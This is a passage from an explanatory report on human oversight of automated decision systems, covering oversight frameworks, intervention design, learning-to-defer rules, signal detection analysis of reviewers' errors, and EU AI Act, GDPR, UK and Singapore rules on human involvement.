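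The framework has three preconditions for monitoring (information must be available, noticed and correctly interpreted) and two for intervention. The overseer must be capable of acting, which includes having permission, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation. A suitable intervention must also be feasible at that moment. A clinical lead may have full authority to suspend the scanning tool but no practical way to do so if the hospital has too few radiologists to read the scans without it.

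Gaube and colleagues also set three standards for success. The lowest is handover, in which a person takes over safely when the system reaches its limits. The next is detecting and correcting the system's errors, and the highest is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The Tempe operator failed at handover, while most of the bail judges fell short of synergy because the algorithm would have done better without them. An organisation that says its oversight works should say which standard it means.

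### A completed template for a hiring tool

The framework comes with a template that an organisation can fill in for its own system. Suppose a supermarket chain receives 500 applications for ten store manager jobs. It buys software that ranks applicants by their CVs and written answers, and a recruiter decides whom to interview.

The task layer might read as follows. The task is to choose 50 people for interview, and the main risk is rejecting suitable applicants unfairly. The software ranks everyone but tends to mark people down for career breaks. The recruiter may choose anyone, though her manager expects the list within two days.

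The oversight layer needs an entry for each kind of oversight:

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Recruiter | Data analyst | Employment-law officer |
| Monitor | The 50 highest-ranked applications | Rankings across all vacancies, monthly | Complaints and the analyst's reports |
| Assess risk | Does the ranking fit the application? | Do career breaks lower rankings unfairly? | Could the pattern be unlawful? |
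| Decide | By her own judgement, with a written reason | With the head of recruitment | With the company's lawyers |
| Intervene | Add or remove an applicant | Ask the provider to correct the software | Suspend the software |

The completed table shows that the recruiter is supposed to catch unfair rejections but reads only the 50 applications that the software ranked highest. If it wrongly ranks 20 suitable people lower, she sees none of their applications. She has the authority to interview them and may be willing to, but she lacks the information she needs.

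The company could ask her to read another 30 applications, chosen at random from the remaining 450. She would then expect to find one or two of the 20:

*30 ÷ 450 × 20 ≈ 1.3*

One or two cases won't show a pattern, but over 40 similar rounds of hiring the company would collect about 53. That might be enough for the analyst to notice that many of these people had taken career breaks. This works only if the recruiter records what she finds and passes it on. The two-day deadline gives her a reason to skip the extra reading, so the company would have to change the deadline too.

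Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, which involved a tool that scores recorded video interviews, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. Members of the team that wrote the framework completed all four examples, so whether the template helps anyone else is still untested.

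### Interventions that end by themselves

The template records what an overseer may do but gives less detail on how easy it should be to intervene. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) addresses that question. It defines an intervention as a user's action that temporarily changes an automated process and lets the system carry on afterwards. This differs from an emergency stop, which ends the process, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently.

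Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. The driver might pause it while a group of children passes, or take over the steering to keep the wheels off the soil around a tree. She might also tell the car to turn earlier than usual. In each case, the car then returns to its normal behaviour.

An interface for intervention must let the user see the relevant parts of the process, show her what she can do, and make an intervention quick to start, finish and undo. The system must also return to normal by itself, so she can't forget to switch it back, and let her see that it has done so. She also needs some explanation of what is wrong. If the car is heading for the tree because its camera is dirty, she can clean the camera, but if the car can't recognise the soil, she must watch for the problem every time.

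Herrmann extends the idea from machines in motion to decisions about individual cases. A user might set an output aside until new information arrives, much as clinicians can pause a TREWS alert. She might also change the decision for one case, or temporarily alter the data or rules behind it. Users can also intervene as an experiment. For example, a plant operator with a spare pump ready might ignore a warning that the old one is about to fail, to find out how reliable the warnings are. A hospital couldn't ethically test its sepsis alerts this way, because it would have to leave patients untreated.

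By this definition, an allow-rule in Claude Code is a reconfiguration, because it stays in force after the user forgets it. A permission that expired at the end of the task would be closer to what Herrmann has in mind.

Herrmann also argues that interventions should be the exception. If users have to intervene repeatedly, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system.

### How much a person's answer can change

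Chiodo and colleagues classify set-ups by how far a person's input can alter the result. They borrow the theory of computation's "oracle machine", an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the option to stop the machine doesn't count.

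In the formulas below, *x* is the case, *g* and *q* are the machine's calculations, and *f* is the person's answer to a question.

| Set-up | Real questions | Result | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | *g(x)*, or nothing if the person stops it | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | *f(q(x))* | The driver picks one of several routes |
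| Involved interaction | More than one | For example, *f(q₂(x, f(q₁(x))))* | The driver and the planner work out the trip together |

In the last formula, the person's first answer affects the second question, so her judgement shapes the process along the way. Mathematically, one choice at the end can sometimes replace a series of questions. But 20 yes-or-no questions can have more than a million combinations of answers, and nobody could choose sensibly from a list that long.

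This classification does not match the distinction between in the loop and on the loop. Suppose a loan takes effect only if an officer signs it, and she can only sign or block it. Baum and Laux would place her in the loop because nothing happens without her. Chiodo and colleagues would call her role trivial monitoring because she can only accept or stop the machine's output. They use the same label for the Tempe operator, although taking the wheel could have saved a life. By "trivial" they mean the person's influence on the machine's calculation, and they accept that the power to stop the machine can be crucial for safety.

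Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because each real question shows the person something about what the machine is doing and lets her add what she knows. They acknowledge that frequent interaction can hide superficial engagement and that long sessions cause fatigue. Experience with coding agents is another reason for caution. Refusing a command can send an agent down a different path, so Claude Code's original prompts gave users many chances to change the result, but users rarely took them.

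They therefore combine the classification with five sources of failure: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They find all five in the Tempe crash, which makes it harder to blame the crash entirely on one inattentive employee. Some details of their account are doubtful. For instance, they list fatigue among the causes, although the NTSB found no evidence of it.

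Greater involvement can also make responsibility harder to assign. When a loan officer makes one choice at the end, her contribution to a refusal is fairly clear. If she answers 15 questions along the way and the software then refuses the loan, the log may contain every answer without showing which ones led to the refusal. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it unavoidable. They argue that courts shouldn't resolve it by holding the officer liable for the whole outcome.

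## Rules for when a case should go to a person

An organisation that assigns someone to check a system's work must also decide which cases she sees. If she sees all of them, she may have only a minute for each, like the loan officer at the hypothetical bank. A deferral rule is meant to pick out the cases in which her judgement is worth the time it takes.

### The basic rule

Suppose a system decides benefit claims and reports its confidence *c* in each decision, which is the probability that the decision is right. A wrong decision causes a loss *L*, which for now is the same for every kind of mistake. A caseworker deciding the claim instead would be wrong with probability *h*, and her time costs *k*.

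If the system decides, the expected loss is (1 − c)L. If the caseworker decides, the expected loss is hL, plus k for her time. The organisation should therefore hand the case over when:

*(1 − c)L > hL + k*

Dividing by L and rearranging gives a confidence threshold:

*c < 1 − h − k/L*

If L = 1,000, k = 20 and h = 0.05, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93, so claims below 93% confidence go to the caseworker. At 90% confidence, the system's expected loss is 100 and the caseworker's is 70. At 95%, the two are equally accurate, but the system's expected loss is 50 and the caseworker's is still 70 because her time adds 20.

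Higher stakes raise the threshold, but it can't exceed 1 − h, because above that point the caseworker is more likely to be wrong than the system. Even if L is 100,000, the threshold is just under 95%. The relevant h is her error rate on the cases she would receive, which are probably harder than average.

### From Chow's reject rule to learning to defer

The idea of letting a system decline to answer comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when it should do so. The system rejects a case when the probability that its best answer is correct falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

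Chow's rule treats the cost of a rejection as fixed, regardless of who handles the case afterwards. An organisation that counted only the caseworker's time would put that cost at 20 and set the confidence threshold at 98%. It would then send her a claim on which the system was 96% confident, at an expected cost of 70, compared with 40 if the system decided the claim.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) let the person's error rate vary from case to case, an approach they called "learning to defer". They proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case. In their example, a model is bad at detecting a type of skin cancer that lacks the usual pigment. Chow's rule would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.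 If a person is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that if all errors are equally bad and review is free, the best rule defers to a person whenever that person is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also argued for training the model and the deferral rule together. Suppose a caseworker handles self-employed claimants very well, and a simple model can't fit both their claims and those of employees. If the model is trained alone, it may do badly on both groups. If it is trained with a rule that sends self-employed claimants to her, it can be fitted mainly to employees' claims.

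Both papers relied largely on simulated experts, so they show that the methods can work if people behave as modelled. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows a deferral cost of the same form as hL + k, which is a weight times the expert's error, plus a fixed amount.

Much of the work from 2026 examines how the person's error rate changes with fatigue or with the cases she receives. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) instead has the person decide every case and uses the rule only to determine what information she sees. That could limit the influence of bad recommendations, but it saves her no time on routine cases.

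### When review adds more errors than it removes

The deferral rule needs a value for h, but a reviewer who checks a system's output can make two kinds of mistake, leaving a wrong output alone or changing a right one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing these mistakes with signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether they have seen something when the evidence is unclear.

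A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that she flags. Both depend on her sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) and her response bias (how readily she flags an output given the evidence she perceives). More time or better documents might improve her sensitivity. Requiring a written reason for each change, as the Polish labour offices did, would more likely affect her bias.

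Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and reverses every decision she flags. She flags 60% of the wrong decisions (her hit rate) and 10% of the right ones (her false-alarm rate). She fixes 30 errors but introduces 95 new ones, which raises the total from 50 to 115, so the review does harm if both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

In general, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. If both mistakes cost the same and her time is free, review helps when:

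*pH > (1 − p)F, or H/F > (1 − p)/p*

Here, H/F is 6 but (1 − p)/p is 19. With the same hit rate, she would need a false-alarm rate below about 3.2% to do any good. With both rates unchanged, she would do good only if more than about 14% of the outputs were wrong.

The two mistakes often differ in cost. If fixing an error saves *A* and spoiling a right output costs *B*, review is worthwhile when:

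*pHA > (1 − p)FB + k*

With A = 1,000 and k = 20, the 30 corrections save 30,000 and the reviews cost 20,000, leaving 10,000. Review is therefore worthwhile only if the 95 spoiled outputs cost less than about 105 each. That might be realistic if a false alarm only means an extra phone call, but not if it means refusing someone a benefit.

This condition also gives a more exact deferral rule when 1 − c, the chance that the output is wrong in a single case, replaces p. With A and B both 1,000, this reviewer should see only cases below about 83% confidence. The earlier 93% threshold was based on an error rate of 5%, but her error rate on the 1,000 outputs is 11.5%.

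In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right 90% of the time and doctors who are right 80% of the time. If each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and they replace its answer whenever they disagree, they will correct 80% of its errors (the hit rate) and overturn 20% of its correct answers (the false-alarm rate). The ratio of these rates is 4, but review improves accuracy only when the ratio is above 9, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. To improve on the tool, the doctors must recognise which of their disagreements to act on.

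### The same ability with a different threshold

The standard formulas, set out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), separate ability from bias:

*Sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)*

*Bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The reviewer with rates of 60% and 10% has a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a bias of about 0.5. A positive bias means she leans towards leaving outputs alone, so she does harm even though she isn't especially quick to object.

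*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how to calculate the best threshold for flagging from the person's sensitivity, how often what she is looking for occurs, and how good or bad each outcome is. The table applies this calculation to the same 1,000 outputs, treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
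|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Same sensitivity, more reluctant to flag | 21% | 1% | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| Same sensitivity, best threshold | 12% | 0.4% | 6 | 3 | 47 |
| Sensitivity of 3, best threshold | 70% | 0.7% | 35 | 6 | 21 |

Even at the best threshold, the original reviewer removes only about three errors per 1,000 outputs, which would hardly justify her salary. A large improvement requires better sensitivity, and telling her to be more careful may only change how many outputs she flags.

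Overall accuracy can hide these differences. The reviewer in the second row leaves 49 errors and one who never flags anything leaves 50, but their mistakes harm different people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also argues that AI support designs with similar overall performance can lead people to use different thresholds and make different kinds of error.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, describes two ways the explanation accompanying an output could affect oversight. A long, convincing record of the steps taken might lower the overseer's sensitivity by making errors harder to detect. It might also give the overseer more to doubt, biasing it towards rejecting both right and wrong outputs.

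### How the rules fail in use

The deferral rule assumes that confidence is calibrated, meaning that decisions with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. If they are right only 85% of the time, the system's expected loss is 150, while the caseworker's is 70. The rule still leaves them with the system because the reported confidence is above 93%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of case and reported better results on remote-sensing images.

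Calibration may also drift as cases or local records change. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between withholding a prediction because a case is ambiguous and withholding one because it is novel. A claim that falls between two categories should produce low confidence, but a new kind of claim may not, so the system needs a separate test for novelty.

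The rule itself may raise the reviewer's error rate h. Suppose 30% of the bank's 400 daily applications fall below the threshold. At ten minutes each, these 120 applications would take the loan officer 20 hours. If she fits them into her 400-minute day, she has just over three minutes for each and will probably make more mistakes. A fixed k doesn't account for this effect, because each extra case leaves less time for the others.

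Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed thresholds for this reason in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their rule tracks how many cases the person has handled in the session and keeps the total within a set range. They simulated people who improve during a short warm-up and then tire. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% and falls towards 70%. With L and k as before, the basic rule's threshold would start at 88%, rise to 98% and fall towards 68%. Their method was more accurate than earlier ones at the same level of human involvement, but they did not simulate recovery during breaks.

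Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, estimate the person's current reliability from her recent results. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

In the chest X-ray test by Mou and colleagues, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but they had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. They also replayed real answers from three people who had labelled everyday images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. In the simulations, most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern over a session, and feedback on recent answers mattered more when someone departed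 from that pattern.

A system that adapts to fatigue takes over more cases when it estimates that the person is less reliable, which reduces human oversight even if the system is also making mistakes. Mou and colleagues recommend that experts remain able to override the system, and warn that employers could use the records of each person's accuracy to monitor staff.

Review is less likely to help when errors are rare. If only one output in 1,000 is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, H/F must exceed 999 for review to help. People also tend to miss rare targets more often. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this "prevalence effect" in simulated airport screening and real breast-cancer screening.

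A deferral rule changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees. In chest X-ray data where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training cases, Pesenti and colleagues found that three deferral methods deferred between 38% and 48% of that class, but only about 10% of all cases. This may be sensible if those cases are difficult for the model, but it gives the reviewer a very different mix from the one in the clinic.

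In a test of such a mix, 226 people each classified 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants recognised 72% of smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, since people did worse on the common class. The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after a long run of the same one, although this explanation comes from exploratory analysis. The participants weren't experts and received no feedback, so the result may not apply to radiologists. But it does show that a designer can't assume that h measured on an ordinary mix of cases will hold for the deferred ones.

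People may also disagree about L. If a benefits agency counts only the cost of correcting its mistake, it might set L at 100, which lowers the threshold from 93% to 75%. A claimant who could lose her home because of a wrong refusal would set L far higher. Choosing L therefore partly means deciding whose losses count, and an engineer may do this without realising it.

Disputes about fairness affect the hit rate too. Langer and colleagues point out that using signal detection for unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness first. If two auditors use different standards, one may record an override as a hit and the other as a false alarm.

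### Confidence, stakes and random checks

An organisation can also choose cases for review by what a mistake would cost, or choose them at random.

| Trigger | When it is useful | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Confidence matches actual accuracy | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| High stakes or an irreversible action | Someone can identify these cases in advance | Small mistakes repeated many times |
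| Random selection | The organisation needs to know the overall error rate | Most individual mistakes |

A confidence trigger can make review worthwhile by sending the reviewer cases that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the 150 least certain of the 1,000 outputs contain 30 of the 50 errors. If the original reviewer sees only those 150 and her hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, she fixes 18 errors and introduces 12. Total errors fall from 50 to 44, whereas reviewing everything raised them to 115. But she never sees the other 20 errors, and her rates may be worse on difficult cases. A confidence trigger would also have done little to prevent Robodebt's errors, because the calculation gave a definite debt with no sign that averaging was the wrong method.

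A trigger based on stakes doesn't rely on the system's estimate of its own accuracy. Under the basic rule, a person who is wrong 5% of the time shouldn't take over a decision made with 99% confidence, however much is at stake. That conclusion depends on the 99% being accurate. If it isn't, someone may be able to repair the damage from a reversible action, but a deleted database may be gone for good. The person may also be able to find out something the system can't, such as what the user meant by "old branches", which lowers h for that case.

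Anthropic's figures for its agents suggest that irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to check properly. But these actions can be hard to recognise, because a dangerous command can look routine.

Of these triggers, only random checks give an unbiased picture of the cases the system handles alone. If 1% of 10,000 automated decisions are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain two errors on average, but has about a 13% chance of containing none. Random checks therefore protect very few individuals, but over time they can show whether the system's confidence still matches its accuracy. Occasional deferrals can also show whether the person's performance has recovered. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers to a tired expert cannot detect when she improves.

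A reviewer who changes outputs during a random check may add more errors than they fix. Of the 850 outputs above the confidence trigger, 20 are wrong. In a random sample of 50, the original reviewer would on average fix fewer than one error and add about five. The organisation could avoid this by sending her disagreements to a second person before changing any output.

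## What the law requires of human intervention

The law sometimes limits an organisation's choice about when a person steps in. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible and deployers to carry it out. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring, decisions about welfare benefits and some work in courts. Many medical devices that contain AI also count as high-risk. Coding agents generally don't, so the Act largely leaves decisions about permission prompts to the companies that build and use the agents.

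### How the AI Act divides the work

The main oversight requirement, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is that the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider may build safeguards into the software, such as a stop button, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place, such as a second reviewer. It must plan both kinds of measure before it sells the system, so it has to guess how the deployer will work.

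The provider passes on this plan in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and what could affect it, the risks from foreseeable misuse, and the oversight measures. It doesn't explicitly require them to say how long a review takes or how many cases one person can handle. A regulator might treat both as part of the oversight measures, but the software company in the loan example could believe it had complied without writing down the ten minutes its designers assumed for a review.

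Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

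The bank would clearly break these rules if the manual specified ten minutes for each application. If it didn't specify a time, the case would depend on whether "support" includes enough time. Article 26 doesn't mention time or workload, and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The manager who queries every departure from the score might be a clearer problem, because he weakens the officer's authority.

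The provider might share the blame. Article 14 requires oversight to address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from intended use. Reviewers have too little time so often that a provider would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee one-minute reviews.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do. The cases in the table show what each ability would mean in practice, although the Act did not apply to any of them.

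| Part of Article 14(4) | The overseer can | A case where this was difficult |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Allegheny County withheld details of its model from staff |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI system's suggestions were wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Screeners had to relate a two-year forecast to a child's safety that night |
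| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Thai nurses couldn't overrule the rejection of a photograph |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Uber's car gave its operator no warning when it held back braking |

The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much is enough. The part on automation bias is especially weak because it only requires that people can remain aware of it. A provider might try to satisfy this requirement with an on-screen warning, but people who know about the bias can still be affected by it. The list also covers power and knowledge much better than motivation, the last of the four conditions set by Sterz and colleagues.

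Awareness of automation bias is also hard to check, and Langer and colleagues point out that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with such requirements.

Article 14(5) adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

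The word "separately" matters a great deal. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%:

*0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04*

If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the second check leaves the share at 20%. But if the reviewers work independently and each rejects 10% of genuine matches, requiring two confirmations loses 19% of them, because only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% pass both reviews.

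The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the check where people most need it. The general requirements of Article 14 still apply, but a single reviewer may make the same mistake as the London police officers who judged far too many facial-recognition matches to be correct.

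### Using a system for something else

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that uses a system outside its intended purpose may take on the provider's duties as well as its own. The rule's effect depends on whether the system was already high-risk.

If an employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use, the chatbot becomes a high-risk system and the employer becomes its provider. The employer must then meet the design requirements and write the instructions itself. The chatbot's original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, access for testing and information about known limitations, unless it clearly specified in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

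An employer might buy a tool that is already high-risk because it ranks job applicants, then use it to choose which employees to dismiss. The rule about changing a system's purpose wouldn't apply, because it covers only systems that weren't high-risk before. The employer could still become the provider if it substantially modified the tool, which can include changing it in a way that alters the purpose for which the original provider assessed it. If the employer loads different people's records into unchanged software, its legal position is less clear, but it would still be breaking its duty to follow the instructions.

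If the employer uses the tool for its stated purpose but gives the recruiter far too little time, the employer is still a deployer. The design gap might be as harmful as one caused by a new purpose, but the Act deals with it only through the deployer's ordinary duties.

It can also be hard to tell what the original purpose was. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that this is a particular problem for general-purpose and agentic systems. An agent that can read files, write messages and use other software has no obvious limit to its uses, so a small change in what an employee asks it to do could bring it into a high-risk area.

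### Later dates and unfinished guidance

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

The duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and welfare, now start on 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the delays as 16 and 12 months. Because the duties have not started, nobody can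 know yet how strictly authorities will interpret "effective" oversight or "necessary support".

The same regulation also softened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 separately requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems.

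From 19 May to 23 June 2026, the Commission consulted on draft guidelines about which systems are high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* reports that under the draft, a person's involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. A bank couldn't take its scoring tool out of the high-risk category by adding an officer to sign each decision. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission planned further guidelines to help organisations comply.

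More detailed requirements for oversight are likely to come from a harmonised standard, a set of technical specifications that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have a draft on human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's page for the draft, gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry.

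According to DIN's contents list, the draft has sections on several problems that the Act leaves vague: the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias and the independence of people who review biometric matches. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. A loan officer, for example, disregards a score by deciding without it, overrides it by entering a different result, and reverses it by undoing a refusal that has already taken effect. Software might allow one of these but not the others.

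BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The draft may therefore do more to improve what providers build and specify than to change how many people deployers hire.

The standard might still change, or it might progress quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows the bodies to skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry and defer comments to the next version. A related standard on quality management is further along and became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Meanwhile, organisations can use national advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

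### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

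A person can therefore matter before or after the decision. An officer who takes a real part in making the decision keeps it outside Article 22. If the bank automates the decision, an officer may have to review it afterwards at the applicant's request. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture isn't enough for the earlier role, and that the officer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

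In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one company calculated a score and another used it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

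The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, both companies might avoid responsibility for the automated part. SCHUFA could say that it didn't make the decision, and the bank could say that a person did and that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

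The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. If a bank officer signs every refusal but nearly always follows the credit agency's score, the agency has already made an automated decision and needs a legal basis for it.

The court set no percentage for "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. Like a low override rate, a high refusal rate doesn't show whether anyone properly checked the cases. A court would also need to know what else the bank's officer considered and whether any of that could have changed her mind.

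The ruling resembles the EDPS recommendation to treat a system as automated when staff rely heavily on it, although the EDPS says its paper isn't a legal interpretation. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who go further and argue that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort decisions that people supposedly control.

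### The British test and Singapore's voluntary framework

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

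The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should actively check a recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and consider all the available data and other relevant factors. The loan officer with one minute and no easy access to the documents would probably not meet this standard, even though every application needs her approval.

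If a bank decided applications without meaningful human involvement, in the EU it would need to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. In the UK, it could generally automate the decision unless it used especially sensitive data such as health records. It would still have to tell applicants about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

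The British approach gives organisations less reason to pretend that a person is deciding, because they can openly automate more decisions, but people have less protection before a decision takes effect. An applicant has to know that something went wrong and have the time and confidence to complain. Australia's Robodebt scheme placed a similar burden on benefit recipients.

Singapore has taken a voluntary approach to AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it, and to require a person's approval at significant checkpoints. Such checkpoints might come before irreversible actions, such as a payment or the permanent deletion of data, or when an agent behaves unusually.

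The framework also recommends approval requests that people can easily understand, training on how agents tend to fail, and regular checks on whether the oversight works. These recommendations fit the experience with coding agents better than a rule requiring approval for every action would. But the framework itself sets no penalty for ignoring this advice, and someone still has to identify which actions are risky enough to need a checkpoint.

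### Green's case against oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and, in the final version published in 2022, questions whether such rules can work at all. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that a person keeps discretion, and others ask for meaningful human input. Langer and colleagues list Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries outside Europe that enforce similar requirements.

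Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require of them. They often follow wrong recommendations, override good ones and struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy. Explanations don't reliably help, and may make people trust a system more even when it is wrong. The results for most of the bail judges support his argument, while Allegheny County's staff are a partial exception.

More recent research suggests that using an AI system can also make reviewers worse at checking it. Spatola found that people given direct answers by an AI system relied on it more over time, and then missed even obvious errors. An agency that tests its reviewers only in their first week could therefore overestimate how well they will do a year later.

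Green also objects that oversight policies lend legitimacy to flawed tools. An agency criticised for its algorithm's serious mistakes can reassure the public or a court by promising that a person will make the final decision, and then adopt the algorithm without fixing it. The courts that allowed risk scores at sentencing because judges kept their discretion reasoned in much the same way. If the person overseeing an algorithm fails to catch a mistake, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame her.

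This objection applies even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 100 benefit claims a month and reviewers correct 30 of them. If the agency would not have used the algorithm without promising human review, the promise still contributed to the other 70 wrongful refusals.

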